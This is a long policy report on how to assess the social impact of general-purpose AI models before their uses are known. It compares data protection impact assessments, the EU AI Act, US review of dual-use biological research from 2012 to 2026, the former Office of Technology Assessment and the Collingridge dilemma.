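# Assessing the Impact of General-Purpose AI Before Its Uses Are Known

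## Why an impact assessment normally starts from a known use

An impact assessment is a structured study of how a project or product may affect people and society, made to inform a decision about it. Governments and companies assess mines, databases of personal information and, increasingly, software that makes or helps make decisions about people. The study is usually done before the decision (*ex ante*, in legal terms) rather than afterwards (*ex post*).

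General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit this practice badly. One model can do many tasks and go into many products. Its developer usually releases it without knowing most of its downstream uses, meaning what customers, other software makers and the public will do with it. Regulators, courts and developers have still tried to judge the consequences beforehand. Looking at how an assessor works when the use is known helps explain why they find this hard.

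### The steps, and what each takes from the first

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a good example because regulators have spelled out its steps. Organisations in the UK and the EU must carry one out when their plans for personal data are likely to put people at high risk. *How do we do a DPIA?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists seven steps. The organisation decides whether it needs a DPIA, describes what it plans to do with the data, considers whom to consult, asks whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks, chooses measures against them, and signs off. It then keeps the result under review.

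Nearly every step of a DPIA depends on its description of the plan. The description has to cover the "nature, scope, context and purposes" of the plan, including how the organisation will collect and store the data, who will see them, how many people they concern and in what area, whether those people include children, and what the organisation hopes to achieve. The organisation needs to know whose data it will hold before it can ask those people for their views. It has to state its purpose before it can ask whether there is another reasonable way to achieve it. To rate a risk, it combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and both depend on who is exposed and to what. It then chooses measures to reduce particular risks, such as collecting less data, deleting it sooner or training staff. It may have to repeat the DPIA if the nature, scope, context or purposes change substantially.

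Other kinds of assessment follow the same order. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, reduces them to planning and scoping, risk analysis and risk management, which the assessor repeats as circumstances change. Near the beginning, he would also ask whether anyone considered doing the job without automation and what would happen if nobody used the system, a question borrowed from a Canadian government questionnaire for automated decisions. The question is sensible, but assessors can't answer it until they know what job the system will do.

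Assessors can work with some details missing. Staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, complete the description first, on a form that recognises they may not yet know the precise details. A missing retention period has little effect on the later steps, but those steps can't be done without a purpose to assess.

Mantelero points out that human rights assessors used to study mostly industrial activity in one territory, such as a mine in Eritrea, and had to consider a wide range of rights. Most AI products, by contrast, are used around the world but affect only a few rights. Mantelero makes exceptions for "smart city" projects and large language models. Large language models can serve so many purposes that they may affect every fundamental right.

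### Intended purpose, provider and deployer

European product law also ties its duties to a described use, which it calls the intended purpose. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines this as the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company or body that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the company, body or person that uses an AI system in its own work. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems.

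The definition of intended purpose assumes that the provider has a use in mind, but a provider may have none in particular. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, considers that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot determines its specific use, and so defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Act, which names the provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would instead treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's sales material promotes it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can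 settle the question.

The two readings leave the person writing the assessment in much the same position. Under DLA Piper's reading, the model's provider has no intended purpose to assess, while the Commission's reading gives it many, none of them tied to a particular customer, place or number of people.

### A CV-ranking tool and a language model

Some recruiters use a tool that ranks CVs. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. The tool's task is to put suitable applicants near the top, and the people it affects are those who apply to the firms that buy it. Its developer can measure its error rate before selling it.

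Suppose the developer holds back 1,000 old applications from the tool's training. Recruiters had judged 200 of these applicants suitable, 100 men and 100 women. The tool shortlists 90 of the men and 70 of the women, so an employer that receives 5,000 similar applications a year can expect to lose about 50 suitable men and 150 suitable women. The rest of the assessment follows from those figures. The harm is a lost chance of a job, the people to consult are applicants and the groups that speak for them, and the possible measures include retraining the tool or having a person read the low-ranked CVs. The figures rely on the recruiters' judgments being correct, so if the recruiters were unfair to women, the test understates the harm. But an assessor can see that weakness and argue about it.

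A developer may instead sell a large language model through an interface that lets customers' software send it text and receive text back. The developer trained the model to predict missing or following words in a very large body of writing, and there are no applicants or shortlist to examine. One customer may use it to rank CVs, where the worry is discrimination. Another may use it to write children's stories, which could contain unsuitable material. A third may use it to draft legal documents, where it could invent facts or leak client secrets, or computer code, which could have security holes. An average error rate across all these uses would mean very little, even if someone could compute it.

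Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tests of a task-specific system have three properties that policymakers have come to rely on. The tests are targeted, because the training objective shows the evaluator what to measure. They are well scoped, because the evaluator can define the inputs and uses that the system will meet. They are also reproducible, because a second evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics can check the first one's result. These tests usually use a set of held-out cases with known outcomes, as in the CV example.

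On their account, all three are missing for general-purpose models. Without a specific task to test, evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, often with multiple-choice questions, and the link between those scores and performance on a real job is "often quite tenuous". The scope is lost because customers adapt the model. They fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or write their own standing instructions for it, and it can then behave quite differently on what looks like the same task. An evaluator can try only a few of these variations.

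The argument about reproducibility is the weakest of the three. Two laboratories that put the same questions to the same version of a model, with the same settings, can get much the same score, but they can't infer from it how the model will perform as a customer has set it up. Wang and colleagues themselves raise the issue of customers' changes, but it is more a problem for an assessment's scope than for its repeatability. Two other papers give the argument some support. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of how ethics tests relate to the parts of an AI system and the harms it may do, covers only application-specific systems and leaves general-purpose ones to future work because it considers them harder to assess. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, concludes that evaluation has to follow the actual deployment, since new tools or instructions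 can change what a system can do.

Wang and colleagues criticise S.B. 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, on these grounds. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could reasonably cause or materially enable "critical harm". In their view, an assessment of the model alone leaves out the users, the implementation and the organisation around it, and much of the harm depends on these. This seems right for discrimination in hiring or a mishandled benefit claim, but it is less convincing for the harms that S.B. 1047 was about. If a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, an evaluator can find that out without knowing which customer will ask. Wang and colleagues also accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort for severe risks. Their argument rests on earlier research and legal reasoning, with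 no new experiment, so it does not show how far model-level tests go wrong in practice.

### The benefits office

A town benefits office in the EU receives more letters than its staff can read in a day, so it buys a tool that reads them, sorts them by subject and moves the urgent ones to the top. The tool uses a language model that its supplier rents from a large AI company. The AI company is the provider of the model, and the supplier is the provider of the tool. The Act also calls the supplier a downstream provider because it builds someone else's model into its own system. The office is the deployer.

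The office could fill in most of a DPIA's description from its own files. It knows who its claimants are, how many write, in which languages, and what happens when a clerk overlooks a letter about an eviction. The AI company had none of this information when it released the model.

Britain has a real and much larger counterpart. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record from November 2025, describes a service that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day. It uses a version of BART, a Facebook AI language model, that was further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The software pairs a letter with a label such as financial hardship, rephrased as a statement, and the model estimates the probability that the letter supports the statement. BART is tiny by current standards and may well fall outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose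 model, but DWP reused it in the same way. Even if BART scored well on pairs of sentences, Facebook AI would have learned very little about how it would handle letters from people on benefits.

DWP could describe its use in detail. The service looks for eight kinds of vulnerability and sorts the remaining letters into nine themes. An analytics team checks the daily list of people who may need help, and the output is not used to decide who receives a benefit. DWP could also test the service on its actual task. Its developers used at least 15 invented documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed, then adjusted the thresholds. Two real letters are very few for a service of this size, and the team probably learned more from the daily manual checks after launch.

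An assessment can still be poor when the use is known. According to The Independent, DWP does not tell claimants about the tool and wrote in its DPIA that people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". The ICO advises organisations to seek the views of the people concerned unless they have a good reason not to.

### Three kinds of ignorance

There are three ways the AI company supplying the imaginary benefits office could fail to know how the office uses its AI, and each stops the assessment at a different point.

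An assessor may foresee a use without knowing how often it will occur. For example, it is easy to predict that public offices will use general-purpose AI to sort letters, but not whether five offices will do so or five thousand. The assessor can still describe a typical case, work out who is affected and judge how serious a mistake would be, but cannot estimate the likelihood.

The company may know the type of use but not the place or the people. It expects offices to use its tool to sort letters, but does not know that in one town many claimants write in their second language, or that busy clerks there have stopped opening the letters the tool ranks low. It can then only guess how severe the harm might be, and has no particular people to consult. Wang and colleagues observe that specific outcomes may be unforeseeable even where a developer can predict the general field of use. Mantelero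 similarly notes that a provider cannot foresee or properly manage, at a general level, the particular vulnerabilities of the people affected. This is part of the reason Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a separate assessment.

Sometimes nobody has thought of the use at all. For example, a clerk might begin asking the model whether two claimants who say they live apart write so alike that they must share a home. If neither the company, the supplier nor the office's managers listed this use, the assessment cannot begin, because there is no known use to describe. The company can prepare only indirectly, by restricting what the model will do for anyone, or by monitoring its use after release and keeping the means to change the model. By then, change may be difficult, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

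Whether a use is known depends on who is assessing it. A clerk who has started using AI for a new task knows all about that use, while the AI company may not hear of it for years. It therefore matters who does the assessment as well as how they do it.

Several groups have had to judge consequences before the use was settled: American reviewers of hazardous biological research, parliamentary technology assessors, courts, AI companies at launch, human rights assessors and EU lawmakers. Each of their methods handles some kinds of ignorance but not others. This report compares the methods on five questions, using the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which starts from a known use, as the baseline.

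1. Who assesses? For a DPIA it is the organisation that plans to use the data. It may hire outsiders to do the work but stays responsible for it.
2. What sets the assessment off? Either the plan is of a type on an official list, or a first screening finds that it is likely to bring high risk.
3. How likely must a use be before it counts? The ICO's threshold concerns harms: a harm must be more than remote, and a significant possibility of a very serious one may be enough for high risk. There is no threshold for uses, since the organisation has already named its own.
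4. What can anyone do with the result? The organisation can change the plan or drop it. If a high risk remains after all the measures, it has to consult the ICO before it goes ahead.
5. How well has it worked? Mantelero's verdict on DPIAs in practice is poor in one respect. The law asks assessors to consider people's rights and freedoms generally, yet he finds that they give minimal attention to any right other than data protection.

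## Dual-use research review in the United States, from 2012 to 2026

For most of this century, American reviewers of hazardous biology have had to judge how research might be misused without knowing who would misuse it. Scientists do this "dual-use" research for good ends, but someone else could use the results to cause serious harm. A laboratory that studies how a virus spreads can describe its plans in as much detail as a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) requires, but it can't say who will read the results or whether any of them will want to start an epidemic.

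### The dispute over two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. In a 1997 outbreak in Hong Kong, people caught it directly from live poultry, and there was no evidence that it spread from person to person, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a version that could pass between mammals. Two teams had written papers on such work for *Science* and *Nature*. They argued that it would help protect public health. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) recounts that many scholars doubted this and objected to creating so great a risk in the pursuit of knowledge.

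The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, what the journals should do. In late 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In spring 2012 it reviewed revised manuscripts, judged that they would not immediately enable misuse, and supported publishing both, though its members split over one. The researchers had voluntarily stopped their H5N1 work. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed only in early 2013, shortly before the government issued further rules.

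Both versions of the papers described the same experiments. The board had changed its estimate of what an unknown reader could do with the text, and it had little firm evidence for either estimate. Its advice also came very late, when the virus already existed and editors and referees had read the methods. American policy has since concentrated on the earlier decision of whether to fund the research.

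### "Reasonably anticipated" harm, 2012 and 2014

The policies of 2012 and 2014 set up reviews by federal agencies and by the universities and other institutions doing the research. A project came under review only if it used an agent on a short list of pathogens and toxins and involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily. Reviewers then asked whether, on current understanding, the work "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture or national security.

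The test requires reviewers to reasonably anticipate what the research will yield, but the misuse need only be possible. Biologists can often say whether an experiment will probably produce a more transmissible virus. Reviewers have no means of estimating how many would-be attackers exist or how likely one is to succeed, and the test doesn't require them to. Courts, by contrast, usually ask whether the harmful use itself was foreseeable.

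A test that counts any possible misuse would cover almost everything unless it also required grave harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which accounts for at least half of knife crime, though it would be unreasonable to hold the manufacturer responsible. They would reserve the term "dual use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

The lists made screening quick, but they missed anything nobody had thought to add, and the government repeatedly had to patch them. In autumn 2014 it paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more virulent. The pause lasted until 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began a separate review of work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Covid exposed another gap, because the virus kills a small share of those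 it infects but spreads very easily. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that a draft from the advisory board proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy merged the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 into one. The new policy covered more experiments than the old ones but fewer than an earlier proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave the new policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

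On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but OSTP took more than fourteen months. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that, in the meantime, it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy was meant to cover.

The effectiveness of this review is hard to establish. GAO found that HHS agencies generally identify the risks of a pathogen and an experiment, check the proposed safeguards, and can refuse funding if the risks remain. But HHS reports on its higher-risk projects only to other federal bodies. In 2023 GAO urged HHS to adopt standard terms for picking out proposals and to publish how it applies its criteria, but HHS had done neither by December 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many proposals the reviewers changed or refused.

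The benefits are also hard to judge. GAO found that the research had added to knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but it found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO based that finding on a small body of opinion from eleven publications (seven of them commentaries), some official reports and eight interviews.

### The policy of 20 July 2026

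The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 revision. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous by changing its properties. (It also restricts research in certain foreign countries.) The list of agents has gone. Any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing now counts, and reviewers look for seven outcomes:

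1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, or easier to transmit or spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
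6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are close to the seven categories that the advisory board drew up in 2007, but the 2007 list left out work that disrupted immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason. The 2026 list has no such exception, though under a footnote reviewers are to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

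Besides having an outcome on the list, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm product. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of research societies, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

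The government will not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. It may fund "potential" gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of them, but only after an independent body confirms that the project is not of the prohibited kind. The researchers must submit a plan to alter the experiment so that it stays within what is permitted. Under the policy, however, this plan cannot be used to allow even potential gain-of-function research. That restriction is hard to reconcile with having the review.

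The policy defines "has the potential" as covering an outcome that people with relevant expertise would generally expect "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. This standard is more workable than the earlier guidelines that Grinbaum and Adomaitis criticise, which asked scientists to consider scenarios "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. However, it sets the same threshold for every outcome, no matter how bad, whereas the ICO's guidance for DPIAs accepts a lower likelihood when the harm would be very serious.

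The policy uses "has the potential" to decide, among other things, which institutions need a review committee. For the research that needs federal review, it uses "could potentially result in", which it does not define. It also does not define "substantial risk", on which the prohibition depends. The text does not settle whether the expert test applies throughout, though a researcher may reasonably assume that it does.

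### Who reviews, and what a mistake costs

The scientist seeking the grant makes the first assessment. Before applying, this principal investigator must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the project may qualify, the investigator works with an institutional review entity on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The review entity is a committee of at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Once an agency is seriously considering the project, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

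The agency sends these to a single federal review body, whose members are to include specialists in microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the final decision, and the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year afterwards.

All of this depends on the first answer, and an investigator has an obvious reason to write "no". Agencies must therefore look at the attestations for every proposal they consider funding. The federal body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative attestations each year, though it could audit none. Suppose 1,000 investigators answer "no" and eight of them are wrong. A 25% audit would include two of those eight on average, and the auditors would still have to recognise the mistakes.

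Researchers sometimes produce dangerous results they did not expect. If funded work at any time meets the definition of prohibited research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Failing "to recognize and report" such a result can end the project's funding and bar the investigator and the institution from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

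The duty to stop is sensible because it applies as soon as someone can see an outcome that no reviewer predicted. The penalty is harsher than it looks because it covers failing to recognise the result as well as failing to report it, so a scientist who honestly misreads the data is at risk. Under the older test, reviewers were answerable only for what current understanding allowed them to anticipate. Cautious investigators may now declare almost all their work as potentially subject to review and fill the federal body's queue, although the paperwork and the wait will tempt others to declare too little.

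### Where things stand in December 2026

The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the federal review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions, but as of early December no notice had appeared that either was in place. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

Projects already flagged stay frozen until the guidance and the review body exist. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced this in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the notice was still on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page in early September. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the freeze covers 40 projects paused in 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so the early screening seems to have caught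 a good deal of work that is far from a pandemic threat.

The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, promises "a single, clear standard" on its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, told *Science* that the ways of implementing the new policy range "from too permissive to too restrictive", in a report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is intended to chill all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology says the categories are too broad, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It warns that shutting down such research would weaken the response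 to future outbreaks.

Lipsitch's complaint is consistent because the wording allows errors in both directions. An agency could stretch "could potentially result in" to cover routine work on a mild pathogen, and also let a dangerous project through by reading "substantial risk" generously. The old list of agents was crude, but two universities reading it would at least have agreed on which projects to look at.

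### Why purely computational research is outside the prohibition

Biologists increasingly design proteins and genomes on computers. The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if it develops models or designs new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. If someone then proposes to make or modify an agent from such a design, the ordinary rules apply.

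The government gives no explicit reason, but the exemption follows from how it defines the danger. All seven outcomes are changes in a physical agent or its hosts, and a computer file does not cause such changes by itself. The administration also wants more AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

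The exemption still fits poorly with the rest of the policy. The policy counts the spread of hazardous information among the possible consequences of research, and a dangerous design is hazardous information. In 2022, Zimmer and Mueller reported that the advisory board had already discussed software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

For now, OSTP is to convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no deadline, no power over any project and no duty to publish. Nextgov describes it as an oversight body that will review the technology, which goes beyond the policy's text.

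A check could also take place when a design is turned into a physical thing. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. A supplier can screen an order without knowing which software produced the sequence or who funded the customer.

### Applying the review to language models

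Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed in 2023 that powerful generative AI research, including work on large language models, should count as dual-use research of concern. Instead of a ban, they wanted standard tests for deliberate abuse, attempts by independent testers to provoke harmful behaviour, published results, watermarks on machine-written text, and agreed rules for sharing responsibility among developers, suppliers and users. To show that the label fits, they reworded each of the board's seven 2007 categories for AI.

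The weakest part of the proposal is its rewording of the biology categories for AI. In biology, each category covers experiments that change an agent in a particular way, and most experiments don't. The AI versions mostly describe the technology as a whole. The category on disrupting immunity becomes an observation that language models have outpaced watermarking and fact-checking. The category on host range becomes a point about the falling cost of building a model, which widens the range of attackers, although a host is a victim. The category on a population's susceptibility becomes one on society's growing reliance on AI.

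A reviewer could answer yes to nearly all of these for any language model, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that language model research as a whole qualifies. Reviewers therefore can't use the categories to separate a small model that runs on a phone from one that can plan a cyberattack. In a closer translation, reviewers would ask whether a new model gives people a dangerous ability that they could not already get from earlier models or a library. Testers can try to measure that, and many models will not give people such an ability.

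COGR, an association of research universities, notes that NIH funds most of the research that the 2024 policy covered, so one agency's grant conditions reach most of the laboratories doing it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that no similar leverage exists for AI, where private companies pay for most development, work in many countries, and compete with cheap models that almost anyone can adapt. They admit that their framework would lack "teeth" and defend it partly for its symbolic and political value.

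The 2026 policy suggests a partial way to extend oversight to privately funded research. An institution that receives any federal life sciences money must screen all of its life sciences research, including work that others fund. An institution that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to comply, but declining may affect its chances of future federal contracts. The same condition could matter to an AI company that sells to the government. It would not affect a foreign developer or a hobbyist, and even in biology the government accepts that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous work at every private laboratory.

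Reviewers are supposed to weigh benefits against risks, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis observe that a generative model has no specific purpose against which to measure its benefits. Experts also disagree about the benefits of gain-of-function research, even though researchers in that field state what they hope to learn from each project.

### Which AI harms the method can catch

Dual-use review can work without a known user because it covers only a few grave outcomes, experts can judge from the work itself whether those outcomes are likely, and there are a few points at which someone can block the work. Some AI harms meet these conditions reasonably well. Guidance on making a chemical or biological weapon is the clearest case, since testers can look for it before release and the company can then withhold or restrict the model. Help with attacks on computer networks is similar, although defenders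 want much the same help. The EU's list of named risks for the most capable models relies on a similar idea.

Discrimination does not fit dual-use review, though anyone can name it in advance. In the imaginary benefits office from the previous section, the tool might rank letters lower if their writers are using a second language, but nobody there is misusing it. Experts would say that practically every language model has a well above trivial chance of treating some groups worse than others, so the threshold would not help them choose which models to examine. No single office would cause anything like a surge in hospital admissions, even if thousands of them together did great damage. The people able to refuse such tools are the thousands of managers who buy them, and a review of the model would not involve those managers.

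Fraud and disinformation fall somewhere in between. The intention is malicious, the outcome is easy to name, and testers can measure how persuasively a model writes. But each message does little harm, and the total harm depends on how many people the messages reach, which a model's developer can't know in advance. Reviewers could justify safeguards against such uses, but they would struggle to say when a model is too dangerous to release.

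Some harms don't appear on any list. In the laboratory, the duty to stop and report partly addresses these harms, because the investigator is watching the agent and can halt the work. An AI company that monitors a model running on its own computers is in a similar position. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can still report what it learns, but it can't recall the copies.

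## Technology assessment, from the US Office of Technology Assessment to public participation

Technology assessors study a technology's wider consequences for society, good and bad, usually to advise a parliament or the public. They often do this while people are still working out what to use the technology for, and unlike reviewers of dual-use research, they start without a list of outcomes to look for. The best-known assessors worked at the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress from 1972 until 1995.

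### How OTA worked

In the 1960s many of the federal government's scientific advisers answered to the president. Members of Congress complained that they had to judge new programmes using information from the people who would spend the money. The 1972 law that created OTA directed it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020).

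OTA could not choose its subjects freely. A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority-party member. A study could also be ordered by OTA's board, which had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. The director could start a study after consulting the board.

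A staff team then did the research. According to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, two-thirds of OTA's roughly 200 staff were researchers, and about 40% of the researchers were temporary recruits for particular studies. Contractors supplied data and case studies. For each major study, OTA also assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, but the staff wrote the report and OTA was responsible for it.

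OTA's finished reports set out policy options, with arguments for and against, and recommended none of them. This suited a Congress divided between two parties. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, contrasts OTA with the National Academies, where experts usually try to agree on what Congress should do. He thinks many members would rather see the options and decide for themselves.

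### A study of computers in 1981

In 1976 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine a new computer system for the tax authority. Other committees asked about the FBI's computerised criminal records, electronic mail and electronic banking, and some asked more broadly how government databases would affect privacy and freedom of information. OTA's board approved a study in March 1978 and the staff started work in October. The resulting report, *Computer-Based National Information Systems*, came out in 1981, almost three years after work began.

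Computers were nearly as open-ended a subject as language models. OTA described them by seven general capabilities, from collecting information to controlling machines, and its examples ran from air traffic control to credit cards. It had planned one large assessment that included case studies. The staff and their advisers came to think that they could say some things about these systems in general, but that full assessments "can only be made in the context of particular systems", with their own users and laws. OTA therefore did what was in effect a two-stage assessment, with an overview of the technology and separate studies of the FBI's records, the Postal Service's part in electronic mail, and electronic payments.

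The advisory panel had about thirty members, including a Postal Service manager, an officer of a postal workers' union, the finance chief of the Gap clothing chain, a lawyer from Consumers Union and several academics. A smaller panel checked the technical forecasts. The staff projected computer technology ten to twenty years ahead, surveyed the industry, social trends and thirteen areas of law, and drew up a long list of possible effects. They then shortened the list, guided by the panel's advice and the committees' requests. OTA kept an issue if it thought the issue was important and likely to need Congress's attention within a few years. It set no minimum probability, as assessments elsewhere do, so the selection depended largely on Congress's timetable.

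Many of OTA's concerns are still relevant, though it raised them without knowing what software anyone would use. It expected small computers in homes and offices, with links to distant databases, and worried that society might become "locked in" to systems with unwelcome effects. It noticed that electronic mail would blur a legal distinction. Postal inspectors could approve a check of the outside of an envelope without a search warrant, but an electronic message might have no outside distinct from its contents. OTA also warned that systems handling huge numbers of benefit claims or student loans might have "subtle biases" that led them to pass normal applications quickly and reject unusual ones, and that people might lose credit or a job because of a statistical prediction about them.

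OTA's forecasts of form and timing were less accurate. It thought it unlikely that a new concept of computer design would change how people used computers within the decade, and it expected most computers to be on a network at least part of the time by 1990. Most people connected later than that, largely through the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed in 1989. The closest things to the Web in OTA's account were information services that subscribers would reach by telephone or television.

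OTA's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* listed computer crime as an important issue but gave it only about two pages. In a student seminar note with the same title, Lewis (2005) found the low ranking of computer crime among the most disturbing things about the study. Lewis also complained that OTA had failed to see that individuals with cheap computers would use government data. That complaint is unfair, since OTA described personal computer owners connecting to national networks, but the one about crime is better founded.

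OTA gave Congress three choices for the federal government's own computer systems. Congress could assess the social effects of each new system as an agency proposed it, but it might apply inconsistent standards, and designers would not know in advance what Congress would object to. It could write one policy for all systems and put an agency in charge, but the policy would be hard to write and would make it harder to consider the peculiarities of each system. Or it could judge each system against common principles, an approach OTA thought had begun with the Privacy Act of 1974. OTA did not choose among them. Congress passed a computer crime law in 1984 and extended wiretapping rules to electronic mail in 1986, but the overview was at most one influence among many.

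OTA's overall performance is hard to judge because much of the evidence is opinion from its supporters and opponents. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Critics said that a report could take eighteen months or more and might arrive after Congress had decided. Some Republicans accused it of bias, especially over a study critical of President Reagan's missile defence plan. In 1995 a Republican Congress ended its funding, arguing that other bodies duplicated its work. OTA's own *The OTA Legacy* disputes this, describing its analysis as deeper and more technical than that of its sister agencies. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it. GAO has taken over part of the job, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

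Richard Sclove, writing for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, argued that OTA made value judgments when it chose which effects to study, and that its reports hid them behind an appearance of objectivity. He also found that OTA had no way to develop and use the informed views of laypeople. Some former staff denied that they had left citizens out. Fred Wood, who had directed the 1981 project, defended OTA's work with organised groups but admitted that it could fall short of full balance.

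### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British academic at the University of Aston, gave a general reason why assessing a technology early is so frustrating. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his statement of it, which rests on four premises:

1. People can change a technology easily only while it is young.
2. At that stage they don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it.
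3. The consequences become clear only after the technology has spread.
4. By then people depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow".

People can therefore act easily only before they have a good reason to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why more effort at the start may not help. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products, use it widely and organise their lives and businesses around it, so some of the facts an assessor wants do not exist yet.

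The 1981 study is a useful test of the second premise. OTA knew about some of the harms, including biased automated decisions, but it could not say which programs would be biased or how many people they would hurt, so it had little basis for restricting any particular program. In this limited sense, the premise is true of most social harms. It is weaker for catastrophic harms, where knowing the kind of harm may be enough to justify stopping an experiment.

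Collingridge distrusted forecasts and did not ask for better ones. Energy planners who fear shortages, for example, assume that demand will grow fast and build power stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast seems to have been right. He called this the "hedging circle".

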